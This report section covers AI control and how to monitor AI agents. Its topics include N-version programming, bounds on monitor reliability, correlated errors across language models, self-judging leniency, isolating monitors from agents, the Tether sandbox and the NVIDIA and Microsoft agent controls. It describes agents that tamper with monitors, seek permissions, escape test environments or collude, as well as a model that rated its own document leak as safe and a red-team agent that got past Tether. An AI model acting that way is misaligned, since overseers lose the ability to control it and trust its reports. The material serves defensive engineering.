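Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was only 0.07%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 inputs with multiple failures. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

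Program 20, from Irvine, would have looked like a good checker for program 8, from Virginia, since it was right on more than 99.9% of inputs. Yet it failed on all 323 of the inputs where program 8 failed. (They were not necessarily wrong in the same way, since an error in any of the 241 results counted as a failure.)

About half the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a line by measuring an angle, and forgot that the angle could be either 0 or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not think any of the common faults came from an ambiguity in the specification. All the common faults in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so the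 faults did not come from one university's teaching.

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped propose N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the result for years. They objected that the programs were small classroom exercises, written without a disciplined method and tested too little. In their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), they had removed 82 faults from six versions before acceptance and found only one pair of identical faults.

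In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They could find no evidence that the UCLA experiment had tested for independence. Their most persuasive reply concerns a NASA study of 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's. The group that analysed those programs included John Kelly, one of the critics, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The complaint about size is fair, but it applies to the UCLA programs too, and Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the problem they tested.

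Redundancy still helped a good deal despite the shared faults. Single programs failed on 0.0007 of inputs on average, while groups of three that voted failed on 0.00004, about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on about 0.000001 of inputs, so anyone who assumed independence would have overestimated the benefit many times over.

### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

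Knight and Leveson's programs all did the same difficult job. A monitor can do a much simpler one, so simple that it may have no faults at all. Littlewood and Rushby show that the probability of both the main system and such a monitor failing together is at most the probability that the main system fails multiplied by the probability that the monitor has any faults.

Their analysis grew out of the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults, so the requirement was a probability of failure on demand no worse than 1 in 1,000. The secondary system was hard-wired and far simpler. Either system could shut down the reactor. It might have been possible to claim that the secondary system had no design faults, though a regulator would not have accepted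 this as certain.

Littlewood and Rushby call a part *perfect* if no design fault will make it fail in a safety-critical way, however long it runs. They write pnpB for the probability that B is not perfect. One way to read a pnpB of 0.01 is that if many teams built such a part for the same problem with the same care, about 1% of the parts would contain a critical fault.

1. The system fails only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
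2. B can fail only if it is imperfect. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The system's pfd is then at most the probability that A fails on the demand and B is imperfect.
3. That probability equals the probability that A fails *given* that B is imperfect, multiplied by pnpB.
4. Knowing that B is imperfect says nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand, so the first factor is simply pfdA.

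The system's pfd is therefore at most pfdA × pnpB.

This product differs from the tempting one at step 4. In the example with easy and hard demands, learning that B has failed on a demand raises the probability that the demand is hard from 1% to 91%, which makes a failure of A much more likely. Learning only that B is imperfect leaves that probability at 1%, because B's imperfection is a fact about B that holds on every demand. The covariance remains, but step 2 has already allowed for its worst possible effect.

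This reasoning treats pfdA and pnpB as known. In reality an assessor has to estimate them, and the estimates may be linked. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the assessor has reason to wonder whether B's developers misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability *C* for common-cause failures, which disable both parts, and assume that such a fault would make the system fail on every demand. The bound becomes

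*C* + (1 − *C*) × PA × PB

where PA and PB are the assessor's estimates of pfdA and pnpB if there is no common fault. They suggest 1 in 100,000 for *C*, 1 in 1,000 for PA and 1 in 100 for PB, which gives a pfd of about 2 in 100,000. If better analysis made the monitor a hundred times less likely to be imperfect, the bound would only fall to about 1 in 100,000, because *C* would remain. British guidance for civil nuclear systems recommends never claiming a smaller probability than that for common-cause failure. Past a certain point, then, effort spent on perfecting the monitor would do more good if it went into finding what the two parts share.

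A single failure in testing also rules out the possibility that B is perfect, and Littlewood and Rushby say that the builder must then replace it entirely. The claim of perfection is most plausible for a very simple part whose builders have proved it correct, preferably with a machine-checked proof. The inspection robot's 5 cm rule might qualify.

### Monitors that act when they should not

Sizewell's two systems acted only on demand. Most of the monitors in this report watch a main system that works continuously, so Littlewood and Rushby use rates of failure over time for them. Dangerous failures that the monitor misses occur at a rate of at most M1 + FA × PB1. FA is the rate at which the main system fails dangerously, PB1 is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at catching such failures, and M1 covers mechanisms that the main system and the monitor both depend on, such as a shared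 sensor.

The monitor also creates a new danger because it can intervene when nothing is wrong. The rate of false interventions is at most M2 + FB2 × PB2, where PB2 is the probability that the monitor is imperfect with respect to false interventions, FB2 is how often it would intervene falsely if it were, and M2 again covers shared mechanisms. The main system's reliability does not appear in this bound because the monitor can cause a false intervention by itself, whereas a missed violation requires the main system to fail first.

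How strict the requirements on the monitor must be depends on how much harm an unneeded intervention could do. If such an intervention is dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that PB2, the probability that the monitor has a fault that could trigger one, might have to be as low as one in a million. One in a thousand could be enough for PB1, the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss a failure of the main system. Thorough testing of the monitor can relax the requirement on PB2 by showing that FB2, the rate at which a faulty monitor would intervene unnecessarily, is small.

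In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor checked whether the data on the aircraft's internal network was plausible, and it treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign that the network had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the instrument displays the pilots needed.

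The monitor did what its specification required, so by Littlewood and Rushby's definition it had not failed, but its norm was a poor indicator of the fault the monitor was meant to detect. A probability of perfection covers only how well the monitor applies its norm. The norm's accuracy varies by situation, so an assessor has to estimate it separately.

Attempts to prevent false alarms can bring back common-cause failures. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. The computer that controlled fuel transfer was calculating the right commands but could not send them. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device's low-fuel alarm unless both fuel computers had failed, and by the warning computer's criteria they had not. Littlewood and Rushby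 suppose that the designers added this condition to avoid false alarms, since a working fuel computer has better data. The condition made the monitor's warning depend on a correct diagnosis of the system it monitored. Littlewood and Rushby would instead have monitored how the fuel was distributed between the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier and probably caused few false alarms.

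### How much an assessor can claim

Some engineers handle dependence informally. They choose pessimistic probabilities of failure on demand for both parts, multiply them, and hope the pessimism covers whatever the parts have in common. Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *not worse than independence*, formalize this by having the assessor state a probability that the two parts do at least as well together as independent ones would.

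In *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) found bounds for a possibly perfect monitor that do not need the assessor to say how the two estimates are linked. Their rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the main system's probability of failure on demand (pfdA) is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that the monitor's probability of not being perfect (pnpB) is below 1 in 10,000. The assessor can then be at least 85% confident that the whole system's probability of failure on demand is below 1 in 100 million. In the worst case, the two claims are never wrong together, so the doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%.

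The doubt left over after a confidence claim can greatly raise the bound on a system's average probability of failure. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which an assessor is 95% confident that part A's pfd is below 1 in 100,000 and 95% confident that the chance of part B being flawed is below 1 in 100. The bound on the average is still about 1 in 20, because both parts could be useless in the remaining 5% of cases. If the assessor is also certain that A's pfd is no worse than 1 in 1,000 and the chance of a flawed B is no worse than 1 in 10, the bound drops to about 5 in a million.

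Zhao and colleagues also relax the idea of perfection, calling a part *quasi-perfect* if its pfd is below some tiny number *ε*. They do this because no amount of testing can distinguish a perfect monitor from one that fails once in a trillion demands, and because their earlier work had found that, on pessimistic assumptions, even an endless run of successes does not raise confidence in perfection. The system's pfd is then at most *ε*(1 − pB) + pA × pB, where pA is A's pfd and pB is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect.

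Successful tests raise confidence in quasi-perfection, though slowly. In one illustration, Zhao and colleagues set *ε* at one in a million and based their starting figures loosely on Knight and Leveson's programs. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on pB had fallen from 78% to 74%. After ten million, it was about 0.014%. An assessor relying on testing alone needs several times 1/*ε* tests. That is feasible for a small piece of software but not for a monitor that must be tested in a real vehicle on a real road.

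### Language models that make the same mistakes

Nobody can plausibly claim that a language model is perfect or nearly so. So if one model monitors another, the assessor has to consider the covariance of their failures and ask how often the two fail on the same cases.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They gave the original specification to agents using 23 models from several companies and had each write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those programs made no errors on a million inputs.

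At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, when independent failures would have produced about 115. This comparison understates the dependence, because most of the 115 comes from one program that failed 10,469 times. Among the Python programs alone, there were 419 joint failures, when independent failures would have produced 24. Using a different company's agent often didn't help. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once, 87 had both programs fail on exactly the same inputs.

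Many of these programs made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, but a much smaller circle can contain the points when they form a long, flat triangle. Changing the programming language made no difference, because nothing about Rust or Pascal would lead a programmer to notice this.

As in 1986, voting helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for groups of three. Most of the gain came from outvoting the very bad program. When two members of a group shared the geometry mistake, they outvoted the third, and the group failed on the same 419 inputs.

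Other measurements come from multiple-choice tests, which cover far more models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 questions, looking at those that both models in a pair got wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would pick the same one a third of the time. The actual pairs did so 60% of the time on average. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, pairs picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

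Kim and colleagues measured how alike two models' errors are, not how often both err, so their measure is not the covariance. The similarity of errors matters for a monitor that works out its own answer and compares it with the main system's. The comparison raises an alarm if the two are wrong in different ways, but detects nothing if they are wrong in the same way. Some of the agreement may be harmless, because wherever the answer key is mistaken, two good models will agree on the correct answer and Kim and colleagues will have counted it as a shared error.

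Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. Among the 71 models, pairs from the same company agreed on their errors only about 2 percentage points more often than comparable pairs from different companies, which suggests that buying the monitor from another supplier makes little difference. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. The models are now several generations old, but the trend with accuracy gives no reason to expect that newer ones differ more.

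Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also report that errors become more alike as models improve, and they tested what this does to a model that acts as a judge. They built a measure of similarity,

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. A κ of 0 means that the models agree no more than their accuracies would predict, and 1 means that they always agree. The measure uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so it also registers differences between two models that pick the same answer with different confidence.

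Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without access to the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Accuracy explains part of this, since good models resemble good judges. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the small Qwen model scored 41%.

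A different model is still useful as a monitor because it will catch some errors that the main system's own model would repeat. But the builder can't multiply the two error rates to estimate how often both will fail together. The builder needs to measure the share of the main system's actual failures that the monitor misses. In the example at the start of this section, that share was 1 in 11, although the monitor's overall error rate was 1 in 900.

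### Models that judge their own actions

The cheapest way to monitor a language-model agent is to ask the agent's own model, after it has acted, whether the action was safe. This monitor shares every fault the model has, and the way the builder asks the question can add another.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate the same actions in different positions in a conversation. In the baseline, the action appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. In the other arrangements, the model rated an action it had just produced, either in the same message or in its next one. In one test, the models wrote patches for real software projects and rated whether the patches were correct. Ratings from a new conversation ranked a working patch above a failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated the patch in its next message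 and 89% when it did so in the same message.

The ratings rose most for bad patches, which are the ones a monitor is meant to catch. In another test, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch with security flaws when it was judging its own work in the conversation. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

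Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch changed the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. The leniency came from where the action appeared in the conversation, and letting models reason more did not consistently reduce it.

Ordinary testing can miss the problem because builders often test a monitor on a fixed set of examples that people or other models produced. When Khullar and colleagues placed another model's patches in the conversation as if the judging model had written them, its ratings separated good patches from bad ones 99% of the time, matching the baseline. The weakness appeared only with patches that the model had written itself. A builder who chose an alarm threshold from the fixed examples would miss more violations in use than expected from the test.

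The same experiment is good evidence that models can judge their own work. The 99% in the baseline came from models rating their own patches, including ones they had just got wrong. Recognising a bad patch was evidently easier than writing a good one, and the models could do it once the patch was in a new conversation. Starting a new conversation is an easy fix, though it takes some extra computation because the monitor can no longer reuse the model's processing of the original one. It removes only the leniency, so a model that does not know that a certain command deletes backups won't know it in a new conversation either. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the figure could be lower for an agent that has been working for hours.

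Another approach is to train a model to report its own misbehaviour in what Joglekar and colleagues call confessions. A confession could draw on what the model was trying to do, which an outside monitor may be unable to observe. But it also requires the model to judge something in its own conversation, and Khullar and colleagues list confessions among the methods that use this arrangement. They compared ways of asking and did not train any model to report on itself, so training may still overcome the leniency they found. A builder could check by having the model confess to its recent actions and comparing the confessions with its verdicts on the same actions in a new conversation.

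## Keeping the monitor out of the main system's reach

A monitor whose faults differ from the main system's can still fail along with it, because the main system may be able to overwrite the monitor's memory, use up its processor time or edit its settings. This can happen by accident, as when a bug in a robot's planner fills the memory that the monitor needs, or deliberately, as when a software agent that keeps getting a "permission denied" message tries to change the permission. *Isolation* means design measures that prevent this interference. Most of them work against both accidents and deliberate attempts, but an agent that tries one approach after another will find gaps that a random fault would rarely hit.

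Suppose the delivery robot's planner and monitor share a computer, a battery, a laser scanner and a set of passwords. Each shared item can let a problem in the planner or the monitor spread to the other, and each needs its own remedy.

### Processor and memory

If the planner and the monitor share a processor, the planner can interfere with the monitor in two ways. It can overwrite the monitor's data in memory, for example shrinking a stop zone from 50 cm to 5 cm. It can also occupy the processor for so long that the monitor doesn't run until after the robot has hit something.

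Putting the monitor on a second computer with its own memory removes both dangers. A cheaper option is *partitioning*, in which a third program runs underneath the planner and the monitor and gives each a fixed area of memory and a fixed share of processor time. Circuits in the processor check every memory access and block any that falls outside the running program's area. The planner might get 90 milliseconds out of every 100, after which it loses the processor whether or not it has finished.

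The monitor is then only as safe as the program that enforces the partitions. An ordinary operating system is too large for anyone to check completely, which was also Anderson's complaint about GCOS III. In 1981 John Rushby proposed a *separation kernel*, a very small program that does little except keep partitions apart and pass messages along routes the designer has approved. Ideally, each partition behaves as if it had its own computer, connected to the others only by those routes.

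The MILS (Multiple Independent Levels of Security) architecture builds on this idea. Information can pass from one security domain to another only through a trustworthy monitor that meets Anderson's requirements. No program may bypass the monitor, even through a lower-level route. Engineers can then evaluate the kernel and the monitor without examining the planner, which is very useful if the planner is a neural network that nobody could evaluate to the same standard.

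Even with a perfect separation kernel, the monitor and the main system share hardware. If the processor burns out, both partitions stop. On a chip with several cores, programs running at the same time also compete for the connection to memory, so a busy planner can slow the monitor down without touching its data.

### Power, clocks and sensors

Two computers that share a power supply can still fail together. If a motor draws a surge of current and the voltage drops, both may restart, or keep running and miscalculate. The usual remedy is to give each computer its own voltage regulator and add a circuit that shuts off the motors when the voltage is too low.

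A shared clock is a less obvious weakness. If it runs slow, every time limit in both computers stretches by the same proportion, so comparing the two computers won't reveal the error. A watchdog timer with its own oscillator can detect the drift. Software monitors depend on clocks too, so the ten-minute approval rule described earlier works only if the agent has no permission to set the clock that the monitor reads.

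Nav2's Collision Monitor doesn't depend on the planner's map, but if it shares a scanner with the planner, dirt on the scanner affects both. The monitor therefore needs its own sensor. A software agent's account of what it did is the equivalent of the planner's map. A monitor that relies on this account will repeat its errors, so it should get events from the operating system or the network instead.

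### Credentials, settings, logs and people

People often run an AI agent under their own account. If they can edit the monitor's rules or shut the monitor down, so can the agent. The remedy is to give the agent its own identity with fewer permissions, and to keep the right to change the rules in an account the agent cannot use. The agent may still be allowed to read the rules, since this can help it comply and a monitor that works only while its rules are secret is fragile anyway.

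Logs need similar protection because a monitor may use them as its memory, and investigators use them as evidence. If the main system writes the log, a fault can cause it to omit important entries or bury them under thousands of others. It is safer for another component to record each action where it takes effect and send the record to a separate machine that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones. Numbering the entries makes it possible to detect missing ones.

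Partitioning cannot stop one team from building the same misunderstanding into both parts. Separate teams only partly solve this, as Knight and Leveson showed, but they also reduce a conflict of interest. A team that is late delivering a planner has an obvious motive to loosen a monitor that keeps stopping the planner. IEC 61508 therefore calls for independent assessors, from an independent person for the least critical systems to an independent organisation for the most critical.

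### One-way flow and one-way authority

Most of these measures apply one of two rules. *One-way information flow* lets the monitor read the main system's data but prevents the main system from writing to the monitor's. *One-way authority* lets the monitor stop the main system without allowing the main system to stop, delay or reconfigure the monitor.

The main system always has some influence over the monitor's verdict, because it produces much of what the monitor reads. This influence is small if the monitor accepts only a number in a fixed format and compares it with a limit. A model judge that reads pages of an agent's text is much easier to influence because the text might persuade it, so some designers hide the agent's reasoning from the judge.

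One-way authority depends on what happens when the monitor sends no signal. If the robot stops only when it receives a stop signal, a cut wire or a crashed monitor leaves it running with no protection. It is safer to let the motors run only while the monitor keeps sending a permission signal, but then every fault in the monitor stops the machine, which is acceptable for a robot on a pavement but not for an aircraft.

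Authority also includes deciding when a check happens. According to Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human*, Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report calls overreliance on human review "a systemic risk" because the system under attack often decides whether to request it. Any monitor that runs only when the agent calls it has the same weakness. People still need to be able to update the monitor or switch it off, but they should use credentials that the main system doesn't hold.

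### What the safety standards require

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 requires that when one computer runs several functions, some more critical than others, all of the software meet the requirements for the most critical function, unless the developers can show that the functions are independent in both space and time. Independence in space means that one function cannot change the data another uses, and independence in time means that it cannot make another fail by taking too much processor time or by locking something the other needs. This rule gives developers a strong financial reason to isolate a monitor from a planner on the same computer, because otherwise they would have to develop the whole planner to the monitor's standard.

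ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, distinguishes between *freedom from interference* and *independence*. Freedom from interference means that no fault in one part can spread to another and lead to a breach of a safety requirement. The standard groups the ways a fault could spread between software parts under timing and execution, memory, and exchange of information. Independence is stricter because it also rules out common-cause failures. A monitor in a well-made partition may be free from interference by the planner, but it isn't independent of the planner if a single power supply failure would disable both.

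ISO 26262 allows a manufacturer to divide a strict safety requirement between two parts and develop each to a less strict level, but only if the parts are independent and not just free from interference.

### The Toyota throttle case

In September 2007 Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway in a 2005 Toyota Camry when the car failed to slow down and crashed. Bookout was badly injured, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Much of the lawsuit, which went to trial in 2013, concerned whether Toyota had separated the throttle control from the functions meant to catch its failures.

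The accelerator pedal in this car controls the throttle electronically, without a cable. Sensors measure the pedal's position, and a computer calculates how far to open the throttle. Michael Barr, an embedded-software engineer who examined the source code for the plaintiffs, testified that the main processor divided its work among about two dozen *tasks*, small programs that take turns running. One of them, called "Task X" in court because its real name was confidential, calculated the throttle angle. It also carried out many of the fail-safe functions meant to respond to a throttle fault.

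Barr testified that a single corrupted bit in memory could stop Task X while the other tasks kept running. Task X contained both the throttle control and fail-safes, so the throttle could stay open with those fail-safes stopped. The processor had a watchdog timer, but according to Barr, a routine driven by a hardware clock kept resetting it even when a task had died. A second chip monitored the main processor, but Barr said that in some circumstances its check would act only after the driver took their foot off the brake, which a driver is unlikely to do in a runaway car.

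Toyota denied that the electronics were defective. Its lawyers argued that Bookout had probably pressed the accelerator by mistake, and that nobody had shown the alleged fault happening in her car. In October 2013 the jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million in compensation. The parties settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

NASA had already studied Toyota's throttle electronics at the request of the US road-safety regulator. Its ten-month study, published in February 2011, found no electronic flaw that could open the throttle far enough to cause dangerous high-speed acceleration. The regulator attributed the known defects to floor mats that trapped the pedal and pedals that stuck. But NASA said the system was too complex for anyone to rule out the electronics as a cause, and that not finding proof of such a fault did not mean one could not occur.

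The verdict doesn't settle what happened in Bookout's car. Barr's evidence was that the software could fail in this way, and a corrupted bit in working memory leaves no trace once the power is off. Whatever caused the crash, the criticism of the design holds if Barr described Task X correctly, because some of the monitoring relied on the task it was supposed to monitor. Moving the fail-safes to a separate, protected task would have helped, as would a watchdog that was reset only when every task had signaled that it was running.

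### Checking an agent's commands before they take effect

Software agents present the same problem. A coding agent runs commands on an operating system, and one short command can start a program that reads hundreds of files and contacts several websites. A monitor often can't determine what a command will do from its text. If the monitor lets the command run to find out, the command may already have done damage by the time the monitor detects it.

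Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe a monitor that runs each command in a disposable copy of the system first.

1. The command runs on a temporary layer over the real files, so its changes don't reach them. A proxy holds any outgoing network request.
2. Tether records the command's *system calls*, the requests it makes to the operating system to open files, write data or use the network.
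3. It translates these into a sequence of simpler actions of 11 kinds, such as "copy this file" or "upload this file to that address".
4. The monitor checks the actions against its rules. If it allows them all, Tether applies the changes and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards them.

The monitor also keeps a sensitivity label for every file. In Sistla and colleagues' example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory into it, and then uploads it again with the same command. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the copy has passed the "sensitive" label on to the report. The label would follow the data through any number of further copies.

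Sistla and colleagues wrote the monitor in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check proofs about programs. They proved four general properties of the way rules combine. For example, adding a permissive rule never cancels a denial, and a blocked action never changes the labels. They also proved that the 24 rules used in their tests provide seven guarantees, each of which holds for sequences of actions of any length. One is that data labelled secret never enters the agent's context (the text its model works from) if the agent starts without secret data. Another is that an agent that has read sensitive or untrusted data cannot gain administrator privileges.

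The proofs begin at step 4, so they don't cover the translation of system calls into actions. If the translation missed a file that a command had read, the proofs would still be valid but would apply to the wrong sequence of events. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation by generating file operations whose correct translation they knew, carrying them out in randomly chosen ways and checking the results against the correct translation. They also had another agent try to defeat Tether, and the agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as they fixed the gaps it exposed.

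They also assumed, without proving it, that the agent cannot tamper with the monitor, so Tether's isolation is much less well verified than its rules. The assumption relies on the operating system's kernel, the tracing tool, the file layer and the proxy all working correctly, which is a lot to trust by Anderson's standard.

In tests on recorded sessions from two sets of software tasks, Tether blocked all 344 harmful sessions and 4.7% of 1,590 harmless ones. Claude Code's Auto Mode, a model judge, caught 91.6% of the same harmful sessions and blocked 9.7% of the harmless ones with its default settings.

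Tether's perfect score covers only the 344 sessions in which it could trace and interpret every action. Tether can't recognise harm that depends on what a text means, such as a malicious change to code that the agent is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28% of sessions in one set and 22% in the other need a language model to read the content. They also refined the rules by running them on benchmark sessions, so the rules could do worse on unfamiliar work. The sessions were also recordings, so the agents could not react to being blocked. Such reactions made a difference in Ray's experiment.

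### Microsoft and NVIDIA move the controls outside the agent

Two large suppliers announced products based on similar principles in autumn 2026, after a series of incidents where AI agents escaped test environments or reached systems they had no permission to use. NVIDIA (2026) compared the problem to the early web, which it said became safe when browsers stopped trusting the code in web pages and confined each page to a sandbox.

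NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform, announced on 28 September, has two main parts. OpenShell is open-source software that runs each agent in a sandbox. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* describes how a supervisor paired with each sandbox checks outgoing requests, while the operating system's kernel restricts the agent's files and processes. Sentry is an optional monitor that runs on a separate data processing unit, a processor that handles a server's network traffic, so it does not rely on the computer where the agent runs.

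In one of NVIDIA's server designs, this unit sits on the only path between the agent and its language model. An agent has to call its model before each new action, so it can't continue without going through the monitor. Cutting the connection would not by itself stop a program the agent had already started or undo a change to a local file, so the server still needs OpenShell running inside it. NVIDIA says that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds and that agents cannot detect it.

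A test of OpenShell shows why a simple check is useful behind one that relies on judgment. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports that NVIDIA had agents try to get write access to a protected code repository over twelve sessions. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions on their proposals and wrongly approved one. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository. The mistake did no harm because the reviewer didn't have the final say, though one error is too few to show how reliable the second check is.

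OpenShell's rules are simpler than Tether's. According to Sistla and colleagues, OpenShell evaluates each request separately and keeps no record of where a file's contents came from, so it would treat both uploads in the inventory example alike. NVIDIA's design therefore provides stronger isolation, at least with Sentry, while Tether can enforce more complex norms. A builder could combine the two.

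Microsoft's announcement on 19 October focused on identity and permissions. "We should not ask a model to be its own security authority," wrote Nadim Abdo, a Microsoft vice-president, in a post quoted by TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted', unveils new security tools*. Abdo argued that the controls on what a model can access, what it can do and whether it keeps running must be placed where the model cannot bypass or tamper with them.

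Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026) describes a design in which each agent has an identity separate from its user's, with only the permissions its current task needs. These permissions shrink or expire as the task changes or ends, and an agent can never gain authority that its user lacks. If the agent starts to look risky, the company can restrict it without locking the employee out. Separate identities also let investigators distinguish the employee's actions from the agent's.

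Microsoft's "Guardian Agents" do part of the monitoring. They investigate why an agent's risk has changed and recommend or apply restrictions, while people set the policies and keep control of important decisions. Hayete Gallot, who heads Microsoft's security business, warned in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises* that agents can be unpredictable and may collude with one another. Guardian Agents are AI agents too, so the same could be true of them. Keeping them outside the main agent's reach protects them from tampering but doesn't prevent them from having the same faults. Microsoft tries to address this by surrounding the AI with deterministic controls and independent evidence, so the protection depends heavily on how much those controls can enforce without the guardians' judgement.

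### What isolation costs

A second computer, sensor or power supply adds to the price of every robot and uses space and battery power. Sentry needs particular NVIDIA hardware. Partitioning costs less per unit but more in engineering, because engineers have to work out the most processor time and memory each part could need and reserve that much, even if the part rarely uses it.

Isolation also causes delay. NVIDIA describes OpenShell's overhead as minimal on NVIDIA processors. Sistla and colleagues give no figure for Tether's overhead, but they say the tracing tool slowed their experiments significantly and suggest replacing it with a faster one. Delay matters more in a robot that has to brake for a child than in a software agent, which is one reason monitors in vehicles tend to apply simple rules.

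An isolated monitor has less information about why the main system did something, and this drawback is the hardest to engineer away. Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 17 came from harmless commands such as a search through every file on the disk, which opens the secret files along with the rest. Tether can't detect whether the agent used the contents of those files, so it treats them as used and blocks later actions. Sistla and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of monitoring through system calls. Another 50 came when the agent edited protected files without being asked to, often while installing software. The agent may have had a good reason for these edits, but Tether had no access to it.

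These error rates would produce mostly false alarms because real violations are rare. If one session in a thousand were harmful, a monitor with Tether's error rates would raise about 47 false alarms for every violation it caught. The monitor could ask the agent to explain its actions, but a faulty or manipulated agent could then persuade it to allow a real violation. Sistla and colleagues suggest that Tether could instead ask the user about unrequested edits and unfamiliar websites. This keeps the agent out of the decision, but a user who gets 47 unnecessary questions for every useful one may stop reading them.

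## Handing control to a simple fallback in vehicles, aircraft and robots

When a monitor in a moving vehicle rejects the planner's command, there is no time to ask a user, so something else has to steer and brake immediately. This is usually a *fallback controller*, a simple program designed only to keep the vehicle safe. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, pioneered this arrangement under the name *Simplex*. Engineers first used it to try out new control software on machines they could not risk crashing, and many now use it to run neural networks.

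### How Simplex works

Simplex has a main system that performs well but that nobody has verified, a fallback controller that somebody has verified, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. They go through the same cycle many times a second:

1. The main system reads the sensors and proposes a command, such as a speed and a steering angle.
2. The monitor predicts the state the vehicle would be in after that command.
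3. If the fallback could still keep the vehicle safe from that state, the monitor lets the command through.
4. If it could not, the fallback takes control and keeps it until the vehicle is well clear of danger.

The safety argument relies on the fallback, the monitor, the sensors and motors they use, and the model of the physics behind step 2, but not on the main system. If the main system sends a nonsensical command, the command fails the test at step 3, and if it sends no command in time, the fallback takes over. The main system can therefore be a neural network that nobody fully understands, or a person.

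Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that designers can replace the main system with one of any complexity without verifying the safety mechanism again. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main system, because a bad one would leave the cautious fallback in control most of the time.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built the trusted and untrusted parts as two partitions on one chip. Their first machine was a motor-driven arm that balances a pole upright. The neural network ran under Linux in the untrusted partition and had no direct access to the motor. The trusted partition read the sensors, ran the monitor and the fallback, and drove the motor. The monitor also checked that the network's latest output was recent, a sensible precaution because the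 slowest of 10,000 outputs took 3.98 milliseconds and the controller needed one every 4 milliseconds.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large language and vision models.

### When the monitor has to switch

A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to distinguish two sets of states. The *constraint set* contains every state that obeys the norm now, while the *safe set* contains only the states from which the controller can keep obeying it. The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the vehicle is still in the fallback's safe set.

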